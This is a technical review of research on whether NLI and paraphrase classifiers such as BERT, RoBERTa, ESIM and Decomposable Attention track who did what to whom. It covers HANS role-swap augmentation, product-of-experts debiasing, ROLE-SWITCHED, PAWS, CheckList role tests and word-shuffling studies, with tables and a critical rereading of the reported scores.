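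The team built its examples from MNLI sentences. A program searched the parse trees that come with MNLI for sentences whose main verb has a single object. It skipped telephone conversations, which are noisy, and sentences whose main verb is "be" or "have" or whose subject or object is a pronoun. It then swapped the subject and object and fixed the verb's agreement, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".

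The program paired these sentences in two ways. The first kept the original MNLI premise and replaced an entailed hypothesis with its swapped version. The second dropped the premise and paired the hypothesis with its swapped version, so the two sentences differed only in who filled which role. The label was neutral in both cases.

The team did not clean the swapped examples, so "The carriage made a lot of noise" became "A lot of noise made the carriage", and swaps with symmetric verbs like "met" got the wrong label. The largest set had 1,215 examples, about 0.3% of MNLI, and the smaller ones had 405 and 101. The team trained 15 classifiers for each size of the most successful set and five for each of the others, and used the 100 earlier runs as the baseline. They drew each set only once, so the spread between runs does not include variation from the choice of sentences.

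### What a few hundred swaps changed

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. The next table gives the share of all false overlap hypotheses in HANS that the classifiers rejected, which was 28% without added examples.

| Added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped sentence, paired with its own original | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Swapped sentence, paired with the MNLI premise | 7% | 40% | 44% |
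| Passive versions, paired with their own original | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| Half swaps, half passives, paired with their own original | 32% | 64% | 71% |
| Both sentences shuffled, with a random label | 26% | 19% | 35% |

The shuffled pairs, used as a control, might have taught BERT that no conclusion follows from words without their order, but training on them did not improve on the baseline. The swaps therefore worked because of their structure, not simply because they broke the link between shared words and entailment. Pairing a swapped sentence with the original MNLI premise probably works less well because the two often differ in wording too, so the order of the participants is not the only clue to the label.

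Accuracy on the plain role swap rose from 19% to 53% with 101 added examples and reached 100% with 405. HANS shares no vocabulary or sentence patterns with the added data, so BERT had learned something more general than a template. BERT also improved on constructions that the added data did not target. It rejected 83% of the false relative-clause hypotheses, such as "The banker called the tourists", up from 33%.

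Some of this improvement, though, came from BERT rejecting more hypotheses, including true ones. With the largest set, its accuracy on entailed overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%, so its accuracy on HANS as a whole rose only from 57% to 62%. Comparing how often the classifiers accepted true and false hypotheses of the same kind separates this caution from understanding.

| Construction in the premise | True hypotheses accepted, before → after | False hypotheses accepted, before → after |
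|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 100% → 86% | 59% → 11% |
| Relative clause | 99% → 89% | 67% → 17% |
| Conjunction | 83% → 66% | 55% → 19% |
| Passive | 100% → 67% | 99% → 87% |

In the first three rows, the gap between true and false hypotheses widened a lot, so BERT got better at telling them apart. A rule like "reject the hypothesis if the nouns have changed order" cannot explain all of this improvement, because in the relative-clause example the banker comes before the tourists in both sentences, and BERT still learned to reject the hypothesis. This is the best evidence in the paper for the Missed Connection Hypothesis.

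On passives, by contrast, BERT did worse than chance after augmentation, accepting 87% of the false ones and only 67% of the true ones. A classifier that had come to rely on noun order would make these mistakes, because true passives reverse the order of the names and false ones keep it.

The 2020 team suggested that the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold for passives. BERT learned language by predicting words, and it may need many more examples to learn what passives imply. Another possible explanation is that the added swaps were nearly useless for teaching passives. The agent comes first in an active sentence, so examples made by swapping active sentences cannot teach BERT to distinguish the agent from the noun that comes first.

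Adding passives did not help either, and accuracy on the false passives was 1% even with the largest set. But the passive sentence was the hypothesis in the added examples, while in HANS it is the premise, so the experiment is a weak test of whether BERT lacks the information.

The benefit was also small for the other two rules. Rejection of false subsequence hypotheses rose from 5% to 23%, and rejection of false constituent hypotheses rose from 13% to 18%.

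### Does the classifier head ignore what the encoder knows?

Delbari and Pilehvar took the missed-connection argument further. They divided the classifier into an encoder, which turns a sentence pair into a vector, and a head, which assigns a label by drawing linear boundaries between vectors. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, froze the encoder, and used the HANS labels to fit a new linear boundary to its vectors for HANS pairs.

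The new boundary separated true from false hypotheses with 95.6% accuracy on held-out pairs. The original head had classified only 32.4% of the false ones correctly. With randomly shuffled labels, the same procedure scored 56.2%, so fitting a boundary in 768 dimensions does not by itself explain the high score.

They then compared a training run that scored 67.6% on HANS with one that scored 52.8%. The two encoders allowed almost the same separation, 95.5% and 95.0%. On this account, runs differ mostly in where the head's boundary happens to fall, and the information in the encoder is stable.

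This result doesn't establish knowledge of roles, because every HANS template has a single correct label and the held-out pairs come from the same thirty templates as the pairs used to fit the boundary. A boundary that separated the sentence patterns would score perfectly even if it didn't track who did what in general. The experiment shows that the encoder distinguishes the patterns, which requires some sensitivity to word order and construction, but not that the same boundary would work on a new pattern.

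Delbari and Pilehvar's own counterexample adds to the doubt. They fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases among Quora questions and tested it on PAWS, a dataset of human-written sentences that a program rearranged. A fitted boundary reached only 61.4%, against 57.2% with random labels. Both the task and the sentences differ, so this result is not conclusive.

It is also unclear how to find the better boundary without labelled test data, as Delbari and Pilehvar acknowledge. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the head, on MNLI pairs rebalanced to remove shortcuts. This lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points, with no gain in robustness to compensate.

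Rebalancing the data for the whole model did little better. Delbari and Pilehvar sorted the MNLI training pairs by how many words the two sentences share and kept equal numbers of each label at every level, which left 235,000 pairs. Accuracy on the false HANS hypotheses rose from 32.4% to 48.8%, but accuracy on the true ones fell from 97.7% to 79.1%. They see this as evidence that the overlap bias is not the main cause of the failure. But balancing removes entailed pairs with high overlap and adds no swapped examples. The model has less reason to predict entailment but no examples of what to use instead of overlap, so one would roughly expect it to trade one kind of error for another.

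Work on individual parts of BERT suggests that the overlap rule and the more careful behaviour rely on some of the same components. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) switched off individual attention heads, the units that determine which other words each word's vector draws on. Removing one head cut accuracy on role swaps by more than 40%, and removing three made accuracy on HANS collapse. The paper concluded that the parts of the network responsible for more complex behaviour build on a shared core that computes simple features such as word overlap. If so, there may be no separate role-tracking mechanism that fine-tuning could switch on.

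### Debiasing without swapped examples

Other repairs keep the same training data but change how much each example counts. In a product of experts, a weak model first learns to predict the label using only shortcuts, such as the amount of word overlap. During training, the main model's probabilities are multiplied by the weak model's and rescaled to sum to one. The weak model is dropped at test time.

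Suppose that, for a pair with high overlap, the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 90% and each other label 5%, while the main model gives each label a third. The combined prediction is then 90%, 5% and 5%. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label with a strength equal to one minus that label's combined probability. The strength is 0.10 if the pair is an entailment and 0.95 if it is neutral. Without the weak model, it would be 0.67 in both cases. Each of the few MNLI pairs that break the overlap rule therefore affects training far more than each of the many that follow it.

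The 2020 augmentation paper compared its swaps with several such methods from 2019. A model trained with product of experts accepted 94% of the true overlap hypotheses and rejected 62% of the false ones, while a model trained on the largest set of swaps accepted 77% and rejected 73%. Product of experts scored 67% on HANS overall, and a method that gave extra weight to difficult training examples scored 74%. The team said they wanted to learn what the training data contributes, so they left the model and training procedure unchanged and were not competing on scores.

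Earlier versions of product of experts needed a person to name the shortcuts. In UNMASK, an updated version that Ravuru and Srivastava introduced in August 2026, GPT-4o proposes surface patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether the sentences share more than half their words. Statistical tests discard patterns that do not predict a label. The system then edits each remaining pattern out of some examples, keeping the correct label, to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. Nine of the ten patterns that reached this stage affected BERT's predictions, and six affected RoBERTa's.

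Ordinary BERT classifiers rejected 9.5% of the false overlap hypotheses on average, and those trained with product of experts rejected 54.3%. Product of experts lowered MNLI accuracy by less than one point, and accuracy on HANS's true hypotheses stayed above 97%. The three repaired runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%, so the repair did not make BERT more consistent between runs. It did clearly help, because even the worst repaired run beat the best ordinary one. The three ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so none of them can have scored above about 24%.

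Variation between runs matters more when scores are close. Simpler ways of finding the shortcuts led to scores of about 40%, but Ravuru and Srivastava ran those with only one seed, and one of the three runs of their own method scored lower. They warn against treating this as a matched comparison.

For RoBERTa, the same repair raised the score from 80.5% to 88.4%, and a version with extra weighting reached 90.2%. Unrepaired RoBERTa did much better than repaired BERT, which suggests that better pretraining helps more than debiasing. These scores cover all five kinds of false overlap hypothesis, so they do not measure accuracy on swaps alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found a similar limit with ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. Product-of-experts training improved scores on tests of overlap and negation,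 but the repaired and ordinary models still made similar kinds of errors.

### Training on machine-written examples

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which could strengthen shortcuts like the overlap rule. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama-2-7B, Meta's open language model from 2023. They trained one copy to classify MNLI pairs and another to write similar pairs, then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the generated pairs.

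The machine-written pairs did contain more overlap. The premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 3.9% of the machine-written entailments, compared with 1.6% of the original ones. But overlap also became more common among the other labels, so it was only a slightly more reliable sign of entailment. By Zhang and Pavlick's counts, 92% of the machine-written pairs with full overlap were entailments, compared with 90% of the originals.

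The researchers expected scores to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS. Six classifiers had started with different amounts of MNLI training, and only the one that started with 20,000 examples clearly showed this pattern. Further training on original MNLI pairs usually helped HANS scores more, or hurt them less, than training on synthetic pairs. The researchers also built a deliberately biased dataset in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Training on it drove accuracy on the false overlap hypotheses towards zero. So a model can learn the overlap rule from its training data even when its base model is much larger than BERT, but ordinary synthetic data doesn't seem biased enough for this to happen reliably.

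### Does success on HANS carry over to other tests?

Researchers judged most of these repairs by their HANS scores, so the value of the repairs depends on whether a higher HANS score means a better classifier in general. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, looked for such a link in two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and tested it repeatedly during training on HANS, PAWS and five other inference datasets.

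Scores on different tests tend to rise together because the model is getting better at its task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each test score from the model's accuracy on data like its training data, then checked whether the residuals were correlated across tests. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the sign could differ between models for the same two tests. Neither larger models nor a different training set made the pattern clearer.

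The evidence is limited because, with 128 MNLI examples, the models averaged only 52% to 62% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, which left little above-chance performance to correlate. Fully fine-tuned classifiers might behave differently. Still, the largest version of OPT, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI, 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS. A repair that works on the template sentences of HANS therefore needs a separate test on rearranged sentences from real text.

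## Swapped names and word-swapped paraphrases

Mitra and colleagues tested role swaps and entity replacements on the same classifiers, which allows a direct comparison of the two edits. They began with ESIM, the recurrent network from the HANS experiments, trained on SNLI. Given the premise "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and the hypothesis "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle", it predicted entailment with 96.29% confidence. It made the same mistake, with 82.21% confidence, on "John went to the kitchen" and "Peter went to the kitchen".

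### Building the two datasets

The role-swap dataset, ROLE-SWITCHED, uses VerbNet verbs that accept the same kind of participant in two roles. For example, both the agent and the recipient of "give" must be animate or an organization. Mitra and colleagues found 47 classes of such verbs and turned VerbNet's example sentences into 89 templates, such as "PersonX lent PersonY a bicycle". They filled the slots with gender-neutral names, then swapped the names to make the hypothesis.

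More pairs came from QA-SRL, a corpus that describes each verb's roles through questions and answers. A program swapped the answers to a verb's two role questions. For example, it turned "Many kinds of power plant have been used to drive propellers" into "Propellers have been used to drive many kinds of power plant".

The second dataset, NER-CHANGED, replaces names. NER stands for named entity recognition, the automatic tagging of names in text. The dataset has 398 templates from bAbI, a collection of very simple sentences like "Mary moved to the hallway", and 945 from a corpus of longer, more complex sentences that mention a person, city or country. Some pairs change a number or a date instead, and people labeled those.

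ROLE-SWITCHED has about 10,400 training pairs and 1,200 test pairs, and NER-CHANGED has 85,700 and 4,200. In both, every entailed pair consists of a sentence and an exact copy of itself. A classifier could therefore score 100% on ROLE-SWITCHED by accepting copies and rejecting everything else, without tracking who acts on whom. The dataset has no entailed passives, which such a classifier would get wrong.

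### Scores before and after training on the new pairs

The table gives accuracy on copies and edited sentences together. "DA" is the Decomposable Attention model from the HANS experiments, and BERT is the large version. The "after" columns give results for classifiers trained on SNLI plus the matching new dataset.

| Classifier | Role swaps, SNLI only | Role swaps, after | Replaced names, SNLI only | Replaced names, after |
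|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 54.6% | 75.1% | 59.3% | 88.4% |
| ESIM | 54.0% | 87.3% | 33.6% | 52.0% |
| BERT | 20.8% | 72.2% | 8.4% | 80.6% |

After the extra training, the three classifiers still scored between 84% and 89% on SNLI. Training on both new datasets at once changed the role-swap scores little. BERT fell to 68.5%, and the other two gained about a point.

BERT's 20.8% is hard to believe. A classifier that accepts every pair is right only on the exact copies, so its score equals their share of the test. ESIM and a modified version of it both scored exactly 53.96%, which suggests that both accepted every pair and that about 54% of the pairs are copies. If so, BERT must have rejected more than half of the copies, which would be very odd for a model that scores 89% on SNLI.

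A master's thesis by one of the paper's three authors supports this doubt. Shrivastava (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Entities and Roles in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the experiments on larger versions of both datasets, with 129,000 training pairs for role swaps. Trained on SNLI alone, BERT scored 49.7% on role swaps and 55.6% on replaced names, in line with the other classifiers. BERT's very low scores in the paper were therefore probably due to a fault in the set-up, not a weakness particular to BERT. The thesis also labels the swaps as contradictions instead of neutral, following SNLI's convention.

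### Why Decomposable Attention cannot detect a swap

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) proposed DA in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* as a small, fast alternative to networks that read a sentence in order. Their idea was that matching words is often enough. For example, a model can match "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake" to infer "Bob is awake" from a long sentence saying that Bob cannot sleep.

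Let a₁, a₂, … be the vectors for the premise's words and b₁, b₂, … those for the hypothesis's words. F, G and H are small neural networks. The model works in three steps:

1. **Attend.** Each pair of words gets a score, eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ)·F(bⱼ). For each premise word, softmax turns its scores into weights that sum to one, and βᵢ is the weighted average of all the hypothesis vectors. For each hypothesis word, αⱼ is the matching average of the premise vectors.
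2. **Compare.** The model computes G(aᵢ, βᵢ) for each premise word and G(bⱼ, αⱼ) for each hypothesis word.
3. **Aggregate.** It adds up the results for each sentence, v₁ = Σᵢ G(aᵢ, βᵢ) and v₂ = Σⱼ G(bⱼ, αⱼ), and H(v₁, v₂) gives the scores for the three labels.

Suppose we reorder the words of the hypothesis. The score between two words depends only on those words, so it stays the same. Each βᵢ is a sum over all the hypothesis words, and order does not affect a sum, so βᵢ and v₁ stay the same too. Each αⱼ moves with its word, so v₂ is the same sum in a different order. H therefore receives the same input and gives the same label.

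A role-swapped hypothesis and an exact copy of the premise contain the same words in different orders, so DA must give them the same label. Because the correct labels differ, it gets at least one wrong. However much data it is trained on, DA therefore cannot score above 50% on a test with one copy and one swap for every premise, and its pair accuracy is always zero.

Even so, the basic model scored 86.3% on SNLI in 2016, matching the best earlier system with about a ninth of its parameters. Word order evidently matters very little for accuracy on SNLI. Parikh and colleagues also offered an optional step, intra-sentence attention, which first gives each word information from the other words in its sentence. Its weights include a term for the distance between two words, so the output can depend on order. This step raised accuracy only to 86.8%, and both versions still accepted "Horses ride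 in a carriage pulled by a dog" as a description of a scene in which horses pull a carriage with a dog in it.

### How DA could still reach 75%

In the thesis, DA scored 49.93% after training on SNLI and the 129,000 role-swap pairs, as the derivation predicts, while ESIM reached 93.72%. Shrivastava attributes the gap to ESIM's recurrent encoder, which DA lacks. DA's accuracy on its training data also fell from 84.6% to 79.0%, close to the roughly 78% it would have scored if it had kept its accuracy on SNLI and got exactly half of the new pairs right.

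The thesis probably switches two figures in the row for a modified DA trained on MNLI and both new datasets. The row lists 69.9% on role swaps, which would be an exception to the rule, and 50.1% on one MNLI test set, although the model scores 70.0% on the other.

The 75.1% in the original paper therefore needs an explanation, but neither the paper nor the thesis gives one, so the explanations here are inferences. The derivation rules out 75% only if copies and swaps of the same sentences appear in equal numbers. If some sentences appear mostly as copies and others mostly as swaps, a model can learn which words go with which label. Capital letters are another possible clue. When "Many kinds of power plant" and "propellers" trade places, "Many" becomes "many" and "propellers" becomes "Propellers". If a model treats these as different words, the hypothesis contains words that the premise lacks.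 The BERT model in these experiments ignores capitals, and it scored lower than DA.

Alternatively, the program may have had some sensitivity to word order, for instance through intra-sentence attention. This seems less likely, since the thesis describes DA as not encoding sequence at all. If the clues were in the data, other classifiers could have used them too, so ESIM's 87.3% and BERT's 72.2% on that test are weak evidence that either model tracked roles.

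With the larger dataset, BERT stayed at 49.8% on role swaps even after training on them, and its training accuracy fell to about the level expected if it got half of the new pairs wrong. Shrivastava's conclusion that BERT cannot capture such differences is too strong, because a smaller BERT learned HANS's role swaps perfectly from 405 examples in the 2020 augmentation experiments. A problem with the training set-up seems more likely.

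ESIM, which did well with SNLI, scored only 50.5% on role swaps when its other training data came from MNLI. Its training accuracy rose slightly, so it cannot have got half of the 129,000 new pairs wrong. It had apparently learned something about the training sentences or names that did not carry over to the test, which used different sentences and names.

### Attention that also compares spelling

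Mitra and colleagues traced the failure on replaced names to the attention step. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and names occur in similar contexts, so the vectors for "John" and "Peter" are close together. When a model compares "John went to the kitchen" with "Peter went to the kitchen", each word matches its counterpart strongly, as it would if the sentences were identical.

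Their remedy mixes the usual score with a test for identical spelling:

e′ᵢⱼ = λᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ + (1 − λᵢⱼ) symᵢⱼ

Here symᵢⱼ is a fixed number w if the two words are spelled the same and zero otherwise. The thesis used w = 30 for DA and w = 200 for ESIM. The value of λ, which lies roughly between 0 and 1, depends on the types of the two words. Automatic taggers sort each word into one of four types (name, number, date or other), and the model learns a weight for each of the sixteen combinations. If λ is close to zero for pairs of names, "John" and "Peter" get a score near zero, while "John" and "John" get a score near w.

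Training on replaced names changed these weights as intended. When modified DA was trained only on SNLI, its λ for two names was 0.54. After replaced names were added to the training data, that λ fell to about −0.02, while λ for two ordinary words was 0.81. The model then compared names by spelling and other words mostly by meaning.

| Classifier | Replaced names, original | Replaced names, modified | Role swaps, original | Role swaps, modified |
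|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (paper) | 88.4% | 96.1% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| ESIM (paper) | 52.0% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| DA (thesis) | 82.9% | 97.8% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| ESIM (thesis) | 69.8% | 99.1% | 93.7% | 90.1% |

All of these classifiers were trained on SNLI plus the matching dataset. The modification clearly helps with replaced names, but only after such training. When trained on SNLI alone, modified ESIM scored 33.1% on replaced names, no better than the original ESIM.

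There is no reason to expect matching names by spelling to help much with role swaps. Every name in a swapped hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so each one has a perfect match regardless of its position. The new formula contains no positions, so modified DA still ignores word order, apart from any effect word order has on the taggers. In ESIM, the vector for "Kendall" as lender differs from the vector for "Kendall" as borrower, because the recurrent encoder has read the surrounding words. Matching by spelling could lead the model to compare these two vectors, but the results do not show a consistent gain. It also has a drawback that neither test measures, since "NYC" and "New York" would count as different.

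### PAWS: reordered sentences with both labels

The entailed pairs in ROLE-SWITCHED are all exact copies, so any change in word order marks a pair as not entailed. PAWS, the paraphrase dataset by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by including reordered sentences that keep their meaning. Two sentences are paraphrases if each entails the other, so "flights from New York to Florida" is not a paraphrase of "flights from Florida to New York". Earlier training data rarely included such pairs. Quora Question Pairs has 400,000 pairs of questions, but only about 1,000 of them use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

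To make new pairs, a program tags each word or phrase in a real sentence with its part of speech or entity type, such as "location". It then refills the slots with the sentence's own words, putting a location only where a location was. A language model scores the resulting sentences, and the program keeps the most probable one unless it is much less probable than the original. Only about 3% of sentences yielded a usable swap, and human reviewers judged 88% of those fluent.

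Most swaps change the meaning, so Zhang and colleagues also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back. This produced pairs like "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". Raters judged 94.9% of these back-translated pairs to be paraphrases. The Wikipedia part has 65,401 pairs, of which 44.2% are paraphrases. The Quora part, which uses only swaps, has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases.

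The table gives accuracy on Quora's ordinary test pairs and on both parts of PAWS. The bottom row is calculated from the overall share of paraphrases in each part, so it is approximate for the test pairs.

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS-Quora, trained on Quora only | PAWS-Quora, with PAWS training | PAWS-Wikipedia, with PAWS training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% | 55.8% |
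| DA | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% | 57.1% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% | 90.4% |
| Always answers "not a paraphrase" | – | 69% | 69% | 56% |

Before training on PAWS, the models' accuracy was close to the share of pairs that are paraphrases, as it would be if they called nearly every pair a paraphrase. Training on about 12,000 PAWS pairs improved BERT a great deal without lowering its accuracy on ordinary Quora questions. DA rose from 33.3% to 67.4%, which is no better than always answering "not a paraphrase". On the Wikipedia part, where the labels are more balanced, DA is barely above that baseline. When Zhang and colleagues gave DA a recurrent encoder, its score there rose from 57.1% to 68.6%, as one would expect if DA had lacked information about word order.

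Some of what models learn from PAWS carries over to other text. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DIIN, a compact convolutional network that did almost as well as BERT. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores about 44%, roughly the share of paraphrases in the test pairs. On Wikipedia pairs, DIIN scored 46.0% after training on ordinary Quora questions, 70.5% after also training on the Quora part of PAWS, and 92.9% after training on the Wikipedia part instead.

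All these figures date from 2019. They are not comparable with the largest OPT model's 2025 PAWS score, because Boglioni and colleagues did not train that model on any PAWS pairs.

### Role tests in CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for each function of a program. CheckList is a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or roles, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, and a directional test makes one that should affect it in a known way. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) introduced a CheckList suite of 184,000 examples for NLI.

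The role tests in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2020 paper use Quora questions. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognize duplicate questions, and both models reached about 91% accuracy on ordinary pairs. The next table gives the share of role-test pairs that RoBERTa got wrong.

| Question pair | Correct answer | RoBERTa's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is Nicole related to Heather? / Is Heather related to Nicole? | Duplicate | 100.0% |
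| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / Is Ethan hurting Sean? | Not duplicate | 100.0% |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Duplicate | 98.6% |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Not duplicate | 100.0% |

With only two possible answers, RoBERTa's failures mean that it called the symmetric swaps different and the asymmetric swaps the same, the opposite of the correct answers. A model that ignored word order would have got the first row right, and one that rejected every reversal would have got the second row right, so the wording of the templates must have influenced RoBERTa's answers. The two passive rows, however, fit a rule based on the order of the names, since RoBERTa rejected nearly all the pairs that reverse the names and accepted all the pairs that keep them in order. BERT showed the same tendency, with failure rates of 65.8% on the third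 row and 97.4% on the fourth. As with the HANS templates, these rates describe a few sentence patterns, not questions in general.

The same models did much better with replaced names than with reversed roles, though they still often missed this obvious change. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in only one of two duplicate questions, for example from Donald Trump to John Green, BERT wrongly kept the label "duplicate" in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%.

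Roles also caused errors in question answering, where a model has to pick out a name instead of comparing two sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a large BERT model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Given "Richard bothers Elizabeth" and asked who is bothered, it failed on 60.8% of such items, more often than if it had chosen between the two names at random. With three people, as in "Jose hates Lisa. Kevin is hated by Lisa. Who hates Kevin?", it failed on 95.7%.

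## Shuffled sentences and what they show about roles

The tests so far used readable sentences. Other studies scrambled the words at random, and the classifiers often gave the right label anyway. A classifier can tolerate scrambled text and still reject a role swap, so this result doesn't show that classifiers ignore word order or can't tell who acts on whom. They can also continue to accept role swaps after learning to reject scrambled text.

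### One hundred shuffles of every pair

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, trained six classifiers on MNLI, including the large version of RoBERTa and the older recurrent network InferSent. They shuffled the premise and hypothesis of each test pair separately, 100 times, moving every word from its original position each time. They dropped pairs containing a sentence of fewer than six words, because short sentences have too few possible orders. In one pair, the hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and RoBERTa still labelled the pair an entailment with both sentences scrambled.

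A scrambled sentence states nothing, so strictly speaking no label is correct. Sinha and colleagues therefore asked how often a classifier gives a scrambled pair the label that was correct for the original. For pair i, with correct label yᵢ and q = 100 shuffled versions, this share is

Pr(i) = (1/q) Σⱼ [M(p̂ⱼ, ĥⱼ) = yᵢ]

where M(p̂ⱼ, ĥⱼ) is the model's label for the j-th shuffled version, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they do not. Ω_x is the share of test pairs for which Pr(i) is greater than a threshold x. Four summary measures follow:

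- **Ω_max** is the share of pairs for which at least one of the 100 shuffles gets the right label.
- **Ω_rand** sets x to one third, the chance level for three labels.
- **Pᶜ** is the average of Pr(i) over pairs that the model labelled correctly in their original order.
- **Pᶠ** is the average over pairs that it first got wrong but got right in at least one shuffle.

RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy on MNLI was 90.6%, and its Ω_max was 98.7%. The paper presents this as raising accuracy just by reordering the words, but acknowledges that picking the successful shuffle requires knowing the right label in advance.

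### What the 98.7% is worth

A classifier that guessed at random would have an independent one-in-three chance of labeling each shuffle correctly. The chance that it would mislabel all 100 shuffles of a pair is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about two in a billion billion, so its Ω_max would be 100%, higher than RoBERTa's. Even a classifier that labeled each shuffle correctly only 4% of the time would score 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%.

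A classifier that ignored word order completely, such as the Decomposable Attention model, would give all 100 shuffles the same label as the original, so its Ω_max would equal its ordinary accuracy. RoBERTa's rise from 90.6% accuracy to an Ω_max of 98.7% therefore shows that reordering the words sometimes changes its label, although the high Ω_max could be read as evidence that it ignores word order.

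The next table compares RoBERTa with three imaginary classifiers that all have its 90.6% accuracy on unshuffled pairs.

| Behaviour on shuffled pairs | Ω_max | Ω_rand | Pᶜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among the three labels | 100% | about 48% | 33% |
| Always answers "neutral" | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |
| Ignores word order | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% |

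The last two columns show that when RoBERTa was right about a pair, it was also right about 70.7% of the pair's shuffles. That is about twice the rate expected from guessing, but well below the 100% expected if it ignored word order. Combining Pᶜ and Pᶠ gives an accuracy of roughly 67% over all shuffled pairs. RoBERTa was usually confident in these labels, so they were not lucky guesses among three options it rated nearly equal.

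The same pattern appears in other data, except where the pairs are hard. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool earlier classifiers. OCNLI is a Chinese dataset, and the classifier in the fourth row was trained on it.

| Model | Test data | Accuracy | Ω_max | Pᶜ | Pᶠ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | MNLI | 90.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% | 38.3% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 88.3% | 98.8% | 76.0% | 40.7% |
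| RoBERTa | ANLI, first round | 45.6% | 89.7% | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| RoBERTa | OCNLI | 78.4% | 98.8% | 72.6% | 33.9% |
| InferSent | MNLI | 65.8% | 90.4% | 84.2% | 35.9% |

RoBERTa looks less sensitive to word order than InferSent by Ω_max but more sensitive by Pᶜ. Pᶜ is the better measure, for the reasons above. On ANLI, Pᶜ is only slightly above chance, so the words alone help RoBERTa little.

MNLI, by contrast, can mostly be solved from the words, whatever their order. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a version of MNLI in which the words of every sentence were scrambled, and it still scored 87.7% on ordinary pairs, 2.9 points less than after normal training. This does not show that a model could learn English from scrambled sentences, because RoBERTa had already learned it from ordinary text.

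They also gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts in NLI, who labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. Comparing these scores with RoBERTa's favours RoBERTa, because every item was a shuffle that it had labelled correctly. On the half of the items whose originals RoBERTa had also got right, the experts scored 65% and 41%. The better score is fairly close to RoBERTa's average of 70.7% on such pairs, so a person can sometimes infer the label from jumbled words too.

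### A scrambled sentence is not a role swap

Shuffling words and swapping roles test different things. For "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors", the words nearly determine the label regardless of their order. "The lawyer pushed the doctor" and its reversal contain the same words, so the label depends on their order. The shuffling procedure also could not have produced this reversal, because it requires every word to move, and swapping "lawyer" and "doctor" leaves the other words in place.

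RoBERTa seems to track roles even though it accepts most shuffles. Ravuru and Srivastava's RoBERTa classifiers rejected most of HANS's false overlap hypotheses, a group that includes role swaps. The comparison is loose because the classifiers come from different training runs.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, ran both kinds of edit on the same models. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another relative of BERT, on tasks from the GLUE collection. For each task they kept only examples that the model got right, balanced the two labels, and reordered one sentence in each example. A model that ignored the edit would keep 100% of its labels. If p is the percentage it keeps, its sensitivity to word order is

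s = (100 − p)/(100 − 50)

where 50 is the chance level. A model reduced to guessing would score 1.

In a second version, they exchanged two random nouns and left everything else in place.

| Task | Labels kept after shuffling | Labels kept after exchanging two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| RTE: does the passage entail the sentence? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
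| Quora: are the two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| MRPC: are the two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| QNLI: does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

CoLA, which tests grammar judgments, was the only task on which shuffling the words reduced the models to guessing. On the entailment tasks, sensitivity to word order was 0.49 for RTE and 0.21 for QNLI. How much a model needs word order therefore depends heavily on the task it was trained for.

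The last column is more direct evidence about roles. If every exchange changed the meaning, a model that detected the change would switch its answer on the positive half of the examples in the last four tasks and keep about 50% of its labels. The models kept 86% to 97%. In one QNLI example, the question of how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", and RoBERTa still predicted, with 99% confidence, that the passage answered it.

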